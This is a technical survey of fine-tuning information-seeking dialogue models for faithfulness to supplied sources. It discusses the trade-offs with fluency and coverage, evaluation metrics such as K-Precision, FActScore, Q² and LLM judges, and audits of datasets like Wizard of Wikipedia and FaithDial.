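# Fine-Tuning Dialogue Systems for Factual Faithfulness and Its Costs to Fluency and Coverage

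## Faithful answers and the three costs they may carry

In an information-seeking dialogue, a person asks questions and a computer system answers them, normally from a supplied text. Hotels, banks and software firms use such systems to answer customers from their own documents. Today's systems use large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. These models write fluently, but they also write things that the supplied text does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can reduce hallucination, but it can also make the model's wording stiffer, make its answers less detailed, or lead it to refuse questions it could have answered.

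Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues (2023), in *Dial BEINFO for Faithfulness*, describe the task as writing a reply $r$ from a knowledge source $\mathcal{K}$ (one or more passages), the dialogue history $\mathcal{H}$ (everything both sides have written so far) and the user's latest query $u$. The passages often come from an automatic search through a larger collection, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can fail, but many studies of faithfulness examine only what the model does with the passages it gets.

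A hypothetical hotel's information page contains two sentences: "We serve breakfast from 7 to 10 on weekdays and from 8 to 11 at weekends. Breakfast costs 15 euros." A guest writes to ask when breakfast is on Sunday and whether it is included. The page is $\mathcal{K}$, the guest's message is $u$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is empty because this is the first message. Razumovskaia and colleagues tested their models in a similar setting, using 200 anonymised conversations about hotel bookings and facilities in which the average guest message was about six words long.

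### Faithful to the source, true of the world

A definition of faithfulness that several later papers build on comes from Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, which introduced a set of corrected training dialogues. In the notation above, a reply $r$ is faithful to $\mathcal{K}$ if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma \subseteq \mathcal{K},\ \Gamma \neq \emptyset,\ \text{such that } \Gamma \models r.$$

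Under this definition, a reply is faithful if it follows from one or more statements in the source, meaning that those statements cannot be true while the reply is false. The whole reply has to follow, so one unsupported clause makes an otherwise good answer unfaithful. The definition does not require a reply to answer the question or to use more than one statement from the source, so a reply that only restates an irrelevant sentence still counts as faithful.

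Replies such as "I don't know" don't fit the definition well, since they don't follow from a source page about breakfast. Dziri and colleagues cover them with a separate rule that when the source lacks the answer, the system should say so and continue the conversation with what the source does contain.

In practice people judge support more loosely than a logician would. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s". They apply this test to what a reply means in its conversation. For example, "He was 25 years old" is unclear on its own, but after two questions about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A passage with his birth date and the album's release date supports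 that statement, though checking it takes some arithmetic.

The hotel example also relies on background knowledge. Neither "Sunday" nor "included" appears on the page, so the reader has to supply that Sunday is part of the weekend and that a breakfast with its own price doesn't come with the room. Most people would accept both, though the second step is a little weaker. Rashkin and colleagues list this sort of background knowledge among the things that make support hard to judge.

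Factuality, unlike faithfulness, requires everything the reply states to be true of the world. If the hotel raised its price to 18 euros last month and nobody updated the page, the reply "15 euros" is faithful to the page but false. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real cases of this kind from medicine, law, software and platform policy. One concerns *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling under which American courts deferred to federal agencies until the Court overruled it in 2024. A system that answers faithfully from a 2020 legal guide will describe the old doctrine.

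When Ahmed and colleagues added one outdated document to medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly unaided, 74 of 83 answers became wrong. In a smaller experiment with a neutral document header, outdated evidence overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. An explicit instruction to follow the document raised those figures to 75% and 66%. These experiments used single questions rather than conversations. Ahmed and colleagues treat the result as misplaced trust, and for a patient it is, but an answer that repeats the old guidance is still faithful by the definition above. Training for faithfulness can't correct a bad source, and if it works like the instruction did, it may make a model more likely to repeat one.

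A statement can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of test cases for summaries, gives the example of stating that water is odourless when the source passage says it has a smell.

The vocabulary is not settled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucination into factuality and faithfulness kinds, much as this report does. But some authors treat the source itself as the "fact", in which case the two words mean the same thing, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "factuality with respect to given context" to mean faithfulness. "Grounding" and "attribution" usually mean faithfulness too.

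### Fine-tuning in outline

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine which word it writes next. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers supply a finished reply for each source and question, and the training raises the probability of that reply word by word by minimising $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{H}, u)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $r_t$ for the reply's $t$-th word. Preference training uses a better and a worse reply to the same question and widens the gap in probability between them. *RAC* (2026) applies it to the clarifying questions a search assistant asks its user, and produces the worse question by mixing in a model trained without the retrieved passages. In training on a reward, the model instead writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.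 Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, train models this way to answer when the source suffices and to decline when it doesn't.

Whatever the method, the model drifts towards what the examples, pairs or scores favour. If a score penalises only unsupported claims, the easiest way to score well is to claim less. Jacovi and colleagues guard their benchmark against this by disqualifying replies that fail to address the request before they count anything as accurate. Otherwise, a model asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a long report could reply that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges, and every word would be supported.

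### What a faithful reply can lose

Here are five replies the hotel's guest might get.

| Name | Reply | Faithful? | Needed facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Sunday breakfast is from 8 to 11. It isn't included, I'm afraid: it's 15 euros extra. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Copied | We serve breakfast from 7 to 10 on weekdays and from 8 to 11 at weekends. Breakfast costs 15 euros. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Thin | We serve breakfast at weekends. | Yes | 0 of 2 |
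| Declining | I'm sorry, I don't have that information. Could you rephrase the question? | No claim about the hotel | 0 of 2 |
| Invented | Sunday breakfast is from 8 to 11, it's included in your room, and there are fresh pancakes. | No | 1 of 2 |

Of the three claims in the invented reply, the page supports one, contradicts another and doesn't mention the third (the pancakes). The reply is also pleasant to read, which makes such errors hard for a guest to catch.

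For *MTRAG*, a test set of 110 conversations, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for answers that were faithful, appropriate to the question, natural and complete. The annotators started from a language model's draft and edited it in 92% of turns. The possible costs of faithfulness training are losses in the other three qualities: appropriateness, naturalness and completeness.

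*Fluency* is how natural, coherent and engaging the reply reads as a turn in a conversation, which takes more than correct grammar. The copied reply is grammatical, but the guest has to find Sunday in it and work out the answer about inclusion without help. Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) draw the same contrast in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* with three replies to a question about the comic-book hero the Flash: one gets the month of his first appearance wrong, one copies the source, and one restates it correctly in new words. They noticed that discouraging invention alone can push a model towards copying. Researchers call copied replies extractive and reworded ones abstractive.

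*Informativeness* is how much supported content a reply gives, often measured by counting supported claims. The thin reply has one and the full reply has two. Papers differ in how they count. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes informativeness in one place as the amount of supported content and in another as the number of facts in the output, right or wrong.

*Content coverage* is the share of the information a good answer needs that the reply contains. It differs from informativeness, because a reply could list ten true things about the breakfast room and still leave out the opening hours. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage for questions about images, using essential facts that human annotators listed in advance. A question about a locomotive had two such facts, its identity and the year it was introduced, so a reply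 with the right locomotive and the wrong year covered half. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the coverage test more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (68.4% of replies versus 58.3%) but avoided contradictions less often (57.3% versus 65.0%).

Coverage can fall in two ways that call for different remedies. An answer may leave out something needed, as the thin reply does. Or the system may abstain, by declining to answer or asking for clarification, even though the source contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this over-abstention. Its opposite, over-answering, is giving an answer when the source doesn't contain one. Abstaining is correct when the source lacks the answer, so the declining reply would have been right if the guest had asked about parking.

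The word "coverage" can be confusing because in Dziri and colleagues' analysis of their dialogues, and in much work on summaries, it means the percentage of a reply's words that also occur in the source. This measures copying, so this report calls it *word coverage* from here on. The thin reply has a word coverage of 100% and a content coverage of zero. The full reply tells the guest everything, but only 7 of its 16 words occur on the hotel's page.

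### Along the frontier or beyond it

If making a model more faithful always made it worse in some other way, the useful question would be how much of each quality to aim for. Economists and engineers represent such trade-offs as a frontier. On a graph with one goal on each axis, each available model is a point. A model is on the frontier if every model that does better on one goal does worse on the other.

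Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off between over-answering and over-abstention in 39 models. They tested the models on single questions, asking each one once with a sufficient source and once with the key information missing. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered only 12% of the questions it should have declined, but declined 48% of those it could have answered. For Qwen3-1.7B with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the corresponding rates were 85% and 1%. Each model is better than the other on one measure, and they sit at opposite ends of the frontier. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on had rates of 17.3% and 8.6%, far better than a compromise between those two extremes would suggest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 48.7% and 8.7%, is worse than Qwen3.5-9B on both measures. It therefore lies inside the frontier, and training could improve it on both without surpassing what existing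 models already achieve.

Comparing a model before and after training is not enough to tell which of these things has happened. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) showed why, using summaries instead of dialogue. They sorted training examples into four groups by word coverage and trained a separate model on each, without trying to improve faithfulness. On a set of news headlines, the model trained on the least copied group had a word coverage of 50% and a faithfulness score of 72%, while the one trained on the most copied group had 87% and 89%, so more copying alone raised faithfulness by 17 points. The four models' scores form a curve against which any method meant to improve faithfulness can be compared. One such method, which drops the training examples that a model fits worst, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised word coverage from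 76.1% to 79.6%, and its result fell slightly below the curve.

For the other costs, it also makes sense to check how faithful the model would have become if it had just written less or declined more often. Some results suggest that the training method matters. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) reports that, for one model answering questions about videos, preference training balanced answering and declining better than supervised training did. Gong and colleagues go further and report that their training shifts the frontier between factuality and informativeness outward, though they tested it on single biographies written from the model's memory.

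Suppose the hotel's system gives some guests the invented reply and others the full reply. Training that turns the inventions and some of the full replies into refusals moves the system along the frontier. Training pushes the frontier outward if it turns inventions into full replies, leaves the existing full replies alone, and reaches a combination no earlier system had reached. For each attempt since 2018, the question is whether training moved the system along the frontier or pushed the frontier outward, and how much of the gain would have come from copying, brevity or refusal alone.

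## How faithfulness and its costs are measured

Researchers need to score each quality separately to tell whether training moved a system along the frontier or pushed it outward. Human readers can provide these scores, but they are expensive. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of four dollars for checking one long reply. Most training studies therefore show people a few hundred replies per model, or none, and rely on automatic measures for the rest. The automatic scores often differ from human scores, sometimes by enough to change a study's apparent findings.

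### Counting shared words

The cheapest measures compare the words of the reply $r$ with those of the knowledge source $\mathcal{K}$. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, proposed K-Precision:

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{number of words in } r \text{ that also occur in } \mathcal{K}}{\text{number of words in } r}$$

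An older measure, K-F1, is the token F1 between the reply and the source. It equals $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is K-Precision and $R$ is K-Recall, the share of the source's words that occur in the reply. A short reply can use only a small part of a long source, so K-F1 falls as the source gets longer, even if the reply stays the same. Adlakha and colleagues introduced K-Precision for this reason.

K-BERTScore gives credit for words with similar meanings as well as exact matches. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence, and the score depends on how close each word's vector is to the nearest one in the other text. "Sunday" can therefore partly match "weekends". But because K-BERTScore measures similarity, contradictory sentences such as "breakfast is included" and "breakfast isn't included" can also score high against each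 other.

K-Precision is the same quantity as word coverage. Researchers who study faithfulness treat a high value as good news, while researchers who study copying treat it as a warning, and the number alone can't settle which of them is right. To see how much of the overlap comes from long copied passages, Dziri and colleagues also report density. They took both measures from work on news summaries that Grusky and colleagues published in 2018. The calculation finds the longest spans that the reply shares with the source. If $f$ runs over these spans and $|\cdot|$ counts words, then

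$$\text{word coverage} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_f |f|^2.$$

Density is the average length of the copied span that each word of the reply belongs to, with uncopied words counting as zero. The hotel's thin reply, "We serve breakfast at weekends", consists of copied spans of three and two words, so its density is $(9+4)/5 = 2.6$. The copied reply is a single 20-word span, so its density is 20. Both replies have a word coverage of 100%.

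### Counting claims

Words are a poor unit for judging support, since one changed digit can make a sentence false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, count atomic facts instead, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. Their method splits a text into its set of atomic facts $\mathcal{A}$, checks each fact $a$ against a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, and computes

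$$f(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a].$$

If $F$ of the $T$ claims in a reply are supported, the reply's factual precision is $F/T$. A model's FActScore is its average factual precision over the prompts it answers, excluding those it declines.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The hotel example doesn't fit the first two well. It is debatable whether the page supports "it isn't included", and the invented pancakes count as much as the invented free breakfast, although only the false claim about free breakfast will cost the guest 15 euros.

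Conversation adds another difficulty because much of it makes no checkable claim. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticize earlier methods for treating every claim as verifiable, and their own method extracts only those that are. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, and that can be checked against a reliable outside source. This definition excludes "I'm afraid" from the hotel's full reply.

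VeriScore searches the web for evidence on each claim, so as designed it measures factuality rather than faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to replace the search results with the supplied passage. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on one task, such as writing biographies, doesn't necessarily correlate with its score on another, such as answering questions at length, so training results based only on biographies may not hold for other tasks.

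Scoring the five hotel replies by hand shows how the measures differ. The count treats "isn't" and "I'm" as single words.

| Reply | K-Precision | Density | Claim precision | Content coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7/16 = 44% | 1.3 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Copied | 20/20 = 100% | 20 | 3/3 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Thin | 5/5 = 100% | 2.6 | 1/1 = 100% | 0/2 = 0% |
| Declining | 0/12 = 0% | 0 | 0/0, undefined | 0/2 = 0% |
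| Invented | 6/17 = 35% | 1.1 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/2 = 50% |

The copied and thin replies get perfect scores on both kinds of precision, though the thin one tells the guest nothing useful. The full reply, the best of the five, scores only nine points above the invented one on K-Precision. Claim precision separates those two properly but doesn't distinguish the full reply from the thin one. It is also undefined for the declining reply, which FActScore would leave out of the average. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can therefore raise its score by abstaining often or by writing fewer facts.

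### Why recall is hard to define

The obvious remedy is to measure recall too, which here means content coverage. This is easy for the hotel guest's question, which asks for two facts, but hard for "tell me about Leonardo da Vinci", because nobody can say how many facts a complete answer contains.

VeriScore divides the number of supported claims in a reply by $N$, an estimate of how many to expect, and combines the result with precision into an F1 score. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), $N$ is the median number of supported claims in all the models' replies for the same domain, but Chen and colleagues describe it as the median number of claims extracted, supported or not.

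The difference matters in small cases. If the five hotel replies came from five models, counting only supported claims would give 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so $N$ would be 1 and the thin reply would have 100% recall and a perfect F1 score. Counting all extracted claims would give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so $N$ would be 2 and the thin reply's F1 would be 67%. Neither version measures whether the guest needed the claim.

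Chen and colleagues call the constant $N$ "semi-arbitrary" and note that a reply with more than $N$ supported claims gets a recall above 1. They report the number of supported claims, $F$, and call it the detail level. This name describes the number more accurately, but the measure still doesn't account for relevance. As they note, a model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score very well on both precision and detail.

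For short factual questions, researchers can compare the reply with a reference answer written in advance. Adlakha and colleagues tested this method on 1,200 replies whose correctness people had judged. Exact match, which requires the reply to be identical to the reference, accepted only 22% of the correct replies, mostly because the models wrote full sentences where the reference had a word or two. Token recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply, correlated better with the human judgments (0.60, against 0.27 for exact match).

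Scoring an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer is unreliable for open questions. For "what was the watergate scandal?", the reference answer described clandestine and often illegal activities by members of the Nixon administration. One model described a political scandal that led to Nixon's resignation, which human judges accepted although it shares few words with the reference. For such questions, someone has to list the facts an answer must include, and some recent training methods use such lists as a reward.

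### Models trained to check support

Other measures use a model to judge faithfulness. Many rely on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Dziri and colleagues trained FaithCritic, a checker for dialogue. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model often used for classifying text, on 34,000 replies paired with their sources.

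FaithCritic's 14,000 negative examples were hallucinated replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a collection of conversations in which one person uses Wikipedia to answer another's questions. The 20,000 positive examples were faithful replies from the same collection and the corrected replies written by Dziri and colleagues' annotators. FaithCritic labels each reply as either faithful or unfaithful, and studies report the percentage of unfaithful replies. A reply with one wrong date therefore counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

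Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, broke the check into steps that a person can inspect:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. In "coffee is very acidic", it marks "coffee".
2. A question-writing model produces a question with that answer: "What is very acidic?"
3. A question-answering model reads the reply and tries the question. If it doesn't come back with "coffee", the program discards the question as faulty.
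4. The same model looks for the answer in the source. Here the source describes coffee as only slightly acidic, so the model finds no answer and the question scores 0.
5. Where the source does give an answer, an identical one scores 1. Otherwise an inference model compares the two, giving 1 if the reply's answer follows from the source's and 0 if they contradict each other. In unclear cases the score is their word overlap.

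A reply's Q² score is the average over all questions. Small talk is hard to score because a greeting has no counterpart in the source. To skip opinions, Honovich and colleagues discard questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your". This rule works better for chat about hobbies than for hotel dialogue, where it would discard factual questions such as "What is included in your room?" (though another question about the same false claim might remain).

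The filter also lets some opinions through. One system's reply began with "purple is my favorite color" and then faithfully stated that purple lies between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, and marked a mismatch. In about 20% of randomly sampled replies, no usable question remained, so the method ran a single inference check on the whole reply instead.

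Q² separated consistent from inconsistent replies with 77.3% accuracy on a set that Honovich and colleagues had labelled by hand, compared with 65.3% for the inference model alone. It did far better at ranking whole systems. When they simulated systems with between 5% and 25% inconsistent replies, the average Q² scores correlated with the true order at 0.98. But the simulated systems drew on the same pool of replies and differed only in how many inconsistent ones they contained. Real systems also differ in style, and if a measure scores a style too high or too low, the system's average will be off no matter how many replies it includes.

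### Where the measures and people disagree

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, built a test set called BEGIN to evaluate faithfulness metrics. Annotators sorted about 12,000 machine-written replies into three groups. A *fully attributable* reply is completely supported by the source. A *not attributable* reply contains some information the source doesn't support, even if that information is true. A *generic* reply, such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic", is too general to need support. The generic label exists so that admitting ignorance doesn't count as badly as inventing something. In a pilot, annotators also tried to separate contradictions from additions and off-topic remarks, but the boundaries were too unclear. The FaithDial project used a later version of the labels that distinguishes partial from full hallucination and adds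 a label for faithful but uncooperative replies.

The BEGIN study tested eight measures, including Q² and inference models, and found that all of them relied on superficial cues and did worse when the source was long. They tended to mark supported replies as unfaithful when the wording was new, and unsupported replies as faithful when they reused the source's words. This bias makes it harder to judge whether faithfulness training reduces fluency, because training that merely teaches copying will look like a gain in faithfulness, while training that teaches accurate rewording may look like a loss.

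Adlakha and colleagues compared measures with human judgements on 544 replies from four language models, about a third of them in conversations. Their results, as correlations where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, were:

| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| Q² | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| FaithCritic | 0.11 |
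| K-BERTScore | 0.00 |
| K-F1 | −0.10 |

K-Precision does surprisingly well for such a crude measure, which is partly why Razumovskaia and colleagues adopted it. However, nobody had tuned the four models on replies that stay close to a source. When Razumovskaia and colleagues tuned models this way, K-Precision on an unfamiliar set of conversations rose from between 90 and 94 to 100 for models of three different sizes. K-Precision can't rank these models when they all score 100, and the scores don't show how much of the rise came from copying.

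FaithCritic is the clearest example of a measure failing on the models it was meant to assess. In Dziri and colleagues' experiments, it flagged hallucination in 1.4% of the replies from their best model, a version of the language model T5 with an extra training objective, while human raters found it in 19.9%. For plain T5 trained on the same corrected dialogues, the figures were 4.3% and 23.2%. The raters saw only 200 replies per model, but chance would account for a gap of five or six points, and these gaps are about 19 points.

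The gap is much smaller for models trained on the uncorrected dialogues. FaithCritic found hallucination in 46.5%, 45.2% and 41.4% of the replies from three such versions of T5, and people found it in 55.8%, 44.2% and 42.5%. The likely reason is how Dziri and colleagues trained the classifier. All its negative examples came from the original conversations, while many of its positive ones were corrections by the project's annotators. The classifier could score well partly by recognising the annotators' style, and a model trained on the same corrections writes in that style whether or not the source supports what it writes.

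No simple adjustment fixes FaithCritic's error, because the error can change direction from one dataset to another. When a T5 model trained on the corrected dialogues replied to conversations from another collection, TopicalChat, FaithCritic flagged 59.3% of its replies and people flagged 41.0%. On CMU-DoG, a collection of conversations about films, FaithCritic flagged 21.8% and people flagged 48.4%.

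The apparent size of an improvement therefore depends on the measure. The following figures all compare T5 trained on the original dialogues with T5 trained on the corrected ones.

| Measure | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated replies, human raters | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Hallucinated replies, FaithCritic | 46.5% | 4.3% |
| Q² (higher is better) | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| BERTScore with the source | 0.41 | 0.41 |
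| Token F1 with the source | 61.7 | 59.2 |

Human evaluators found a large improvement in faithfulness. FaithCritic showed an even larger one, Q² rose only slightly, BERTScore did not change, and token F1 fell slightly. Dziri and colleagues suspect that Q² scored the original model too highly on replies that were only partly hallucinated.

Human labels are imperfect too. In Adlakha and colleagues' study of support, pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of the replies, so some of the disagreement between measures and people comes from disagreement among the people themselves.

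### Language models as judges

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to judge whether a source supports a reply. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In the table of correlations, GPT-4 was the best measure, while GPT-3.5 did worse than counting words.

The most thorough public example is FACTS Grounding, the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues. It contains 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an instruction to use nothing else. These are single requests and not conversations. Three judge models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, examine each reply in two stages:

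- They decide whether it adequately addresses the request. If all three say no, it counts as inaccurate.
- Each judge decides whether the document supports everything in the reply that needs support. One unsupported claim makes the whole reply inaccurate. The final score is the average of the three judges' percentages.

Disqualification lowered scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and swapped the top two models. However, it catches only the worst evasions, because every judge must reject a reply to disqualify it. The second stage still favours short replies. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a reply with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with thirty passes only 55%.

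Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge against human labels on 402 replies. GPT-4o approved 98% of the replies that people had marked as unsupported when given one prompt, but only 32% when given the prompt chosen for it. With their chosen prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 45% of these replies and Gemini 1.5 Pro approved 56%. All three judges agreed with people on 81% to 87% of all replies, but a judge that approved everything would have done about as well, because people had accepted about 87% of them. The judges also rated replies from their own model about 3% higher than the other judges did, so the benchmark averages the scores of all three.

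In December 2025 Cheng and colleagues released a second version with the same requests and new judge models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models tested, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus reached 62.1%, and GPT-5.1 only 50.0%. The best model in January 2025, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, had scored 83.6%, but scores from the two versions aren't comparable because the judges changed. Within the new version, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both scored lower than their predecessors, which suggests that general progress doesn't reliably improve grounding. The scores don't separate invented content from evasive answers.

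Coverage is no easier to judge. For the same suite's questions about images, people and a judge model each marked which of the required facts a reply contained. Their percentages correlated at 0.64, even though annotators had already listed the facts to look for. The most informative tests of abstention use paired questions, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Measuring fluency

People's ratings are the most direct evidence on fluency, but they depend on which replies are rated. Dziri and colleagues asked raters to score a reply from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, engagingness and abstractiveness only if they had already judged it faithful. This prevents engaging but unfaithful replies from raising a model's average, but it also means that each model's average covers a different set of replies. If training turns some unfaithful replies into dull but faithful ones, those replies enter the average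 for the first time, and the score can fall even though no reply that was already faithful became duller.

Raters also agree less about fluency than about support. In Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues' *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), pairs of annotators agreed on attribution 85% of the time. On specificity, meaning how well a reply fits what the other person just said, their five-point ratings were within one point in 71% of cases and at least three points apart in 10%.

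Many studies evaluate replies indirectly, by their similarity to a human-written reference reply. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares word vectors as before, but with the reference in place of the source. A good reply that differs from the reference scores badly, even if the difference is only in length. When Razumovskaia and colleagues trained a model further on a dataset with longer replies and tested it on one with shorter replies, its ROUGE score dropped from 69.6 to 55.9, while K-Precision hardly changed (81.2 to 79.6). They interpret this as a change in style rather than faithfulness. If the reference contains hallucinations, a reply that repeats them also scores higher.

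Chawla and colleagues scored replies without references, using the probability that a separate dialogue model assigns to each reply as the next turn. This measure favours short, bland replies, and on average it rated human replies below those of an ordinary fine-tuned T5. Their automatic measure of attribution, based on inference, instead rewards copying, since a reply that repeats the evidence word for word gets the best possible score.

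They then tried to optimise both measures at once. Their system wrote a short plan before each reply, and a second model edited it to resemble plans that had scored well. With plans made of keywords, nine rounds of editing raised automatic attribution from 0.60 to 0.66 and automatic specificity from 0.37 to 0.38. Human ratings stayed at 0.87 for attribution and fell from 0.78 to 0.76 for specificity. With only 100 examples, the drop could be chance, but the human ratings show no improvement to match the automatic gains.

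Later work on longer answers mostly uses win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's reply to the original model's. A rate of 50% means the judge favoured neither model overall. Win rate combines relevance, tone and organisation in one number, so it can't show which of them changed, and it is a poor check on made-up claims. Chen and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model that reasons step by step before answering, with the similar Qwen 2.5 32B, which doesn't. Both answered without any supplied text. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time, although their factual precision was 38% against Qwen's 51%. QwQ did give more supported claims per answer (27 against 22). DeepSeek-R1 was less precise than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and gave fewer supported claims, but GPT-4o still preferred its answers 55% of the time.

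## 2018–2022: removing invented content from the training dialogues

Fine-tuning on human conversations teaches a model to write what people would have written, whether or not a source supports it. Around 2018, researchers began to publish large collections of conversations in which at least one of the two speakers had a text to draw on, and many dialogue models were trained on them in the following years. Apparently nobody checked how closely the speakers had followed their texts until Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, found that most of the replies contained something the text didn't support. Several of the same researchers then hired editors to rewrite thousands of the conversations, published them as FaithDial, and trained new models on them.

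### Wizards and apprentices

The collection they rewrote, *Wizard of Wikipedia*, comes from Facebook. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) needed example conversations to build a chatbot that could talk knowledgeably about almost anything. They paired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One played the apprentice, a curious learner, and the other played the wizard, who had to inform the apprentice about a topic.

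Whenever the apprentice wrote something, a search program showed the wizard the openings of several matching Wikipedia articles, about 61 sentences in all. The wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence, or on "no sentence used", and then wrote a reply. The collection has 22,311 conversations and 201,999 turns. Its 1,365 topics include commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Wizards chose "no sentence used" in only 6.2% of turns, but this doesn't show that the conversations were well grounded, because wizards could still write anything after selecting a sentence to draw on. The instructions encouraged this by telling wizards that they had just met someone and were "eager to discuss a topic with them", and that they shouldn't simply parrot the text but should present it in a fun and engaging way if they could. The topics came from Persona-Chat, an earlier collection in which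 crowdworkers had invented characters with lines such as "I recently got a cat".

People who follow such instructions talk about themselves. In one conversation with an apprentice who works as a lifeguard, the wizard relays from Wikipedia that lifeguards in some places also carry out mountain rescues, and later admits to not being a very strong swimmer. That reply is fine from a person, but Dinan and colleagues planned to replace the human wizard with a model, and a model that learns to make such personal remarks will be inventing them.

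In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked raters which lines of dialogue a machine could truthfully say, using about 100 lines from each of nine sources. The raters judged about half of the Persona-Chat character lines impossible for a machine, but only about 14% of the wizards' replies. They accepted almost every line from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about things like restaurant reservations.

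### What the audit found

Dziri, Milton and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a reply as hallucinated if any part of it went beyond the passage the speaker had chosen or received, even if that part was true. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences counted too, unless the passage supported them. Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from each of three datasets, and they agreed closely on the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia.

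The other two collections have looser rules. For CMU-DoG, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018), in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, had pairs of crowdworkers chat about 30 films, using lightly edited Wikipedia articles. For TopicalChat, Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2019), in *Topical-Chat*, assigned no explicit roles, and the reading material came from Wikipedia, news articles and the discussion site Reddit. The students' labels, as percentages of the human replies, were:

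| Label | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Partly hallucinated | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Fully hallucinated | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

An uncooperative reply follows from the passage but ignores or misleads the other person.

Over 60% of the replies in each collection were at least partly hallucinated. Four crowdworkers labelled 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucinations in 74.4% of them, compared with the students' 62.0%. The wizards usually mixed a fact from Wikipedia with something of their own, while people in the other two collections more often ignored the text. This may be partly because their texts were longer, averaging 215 words in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat, compared with 27 for a wizard's chosen passage.

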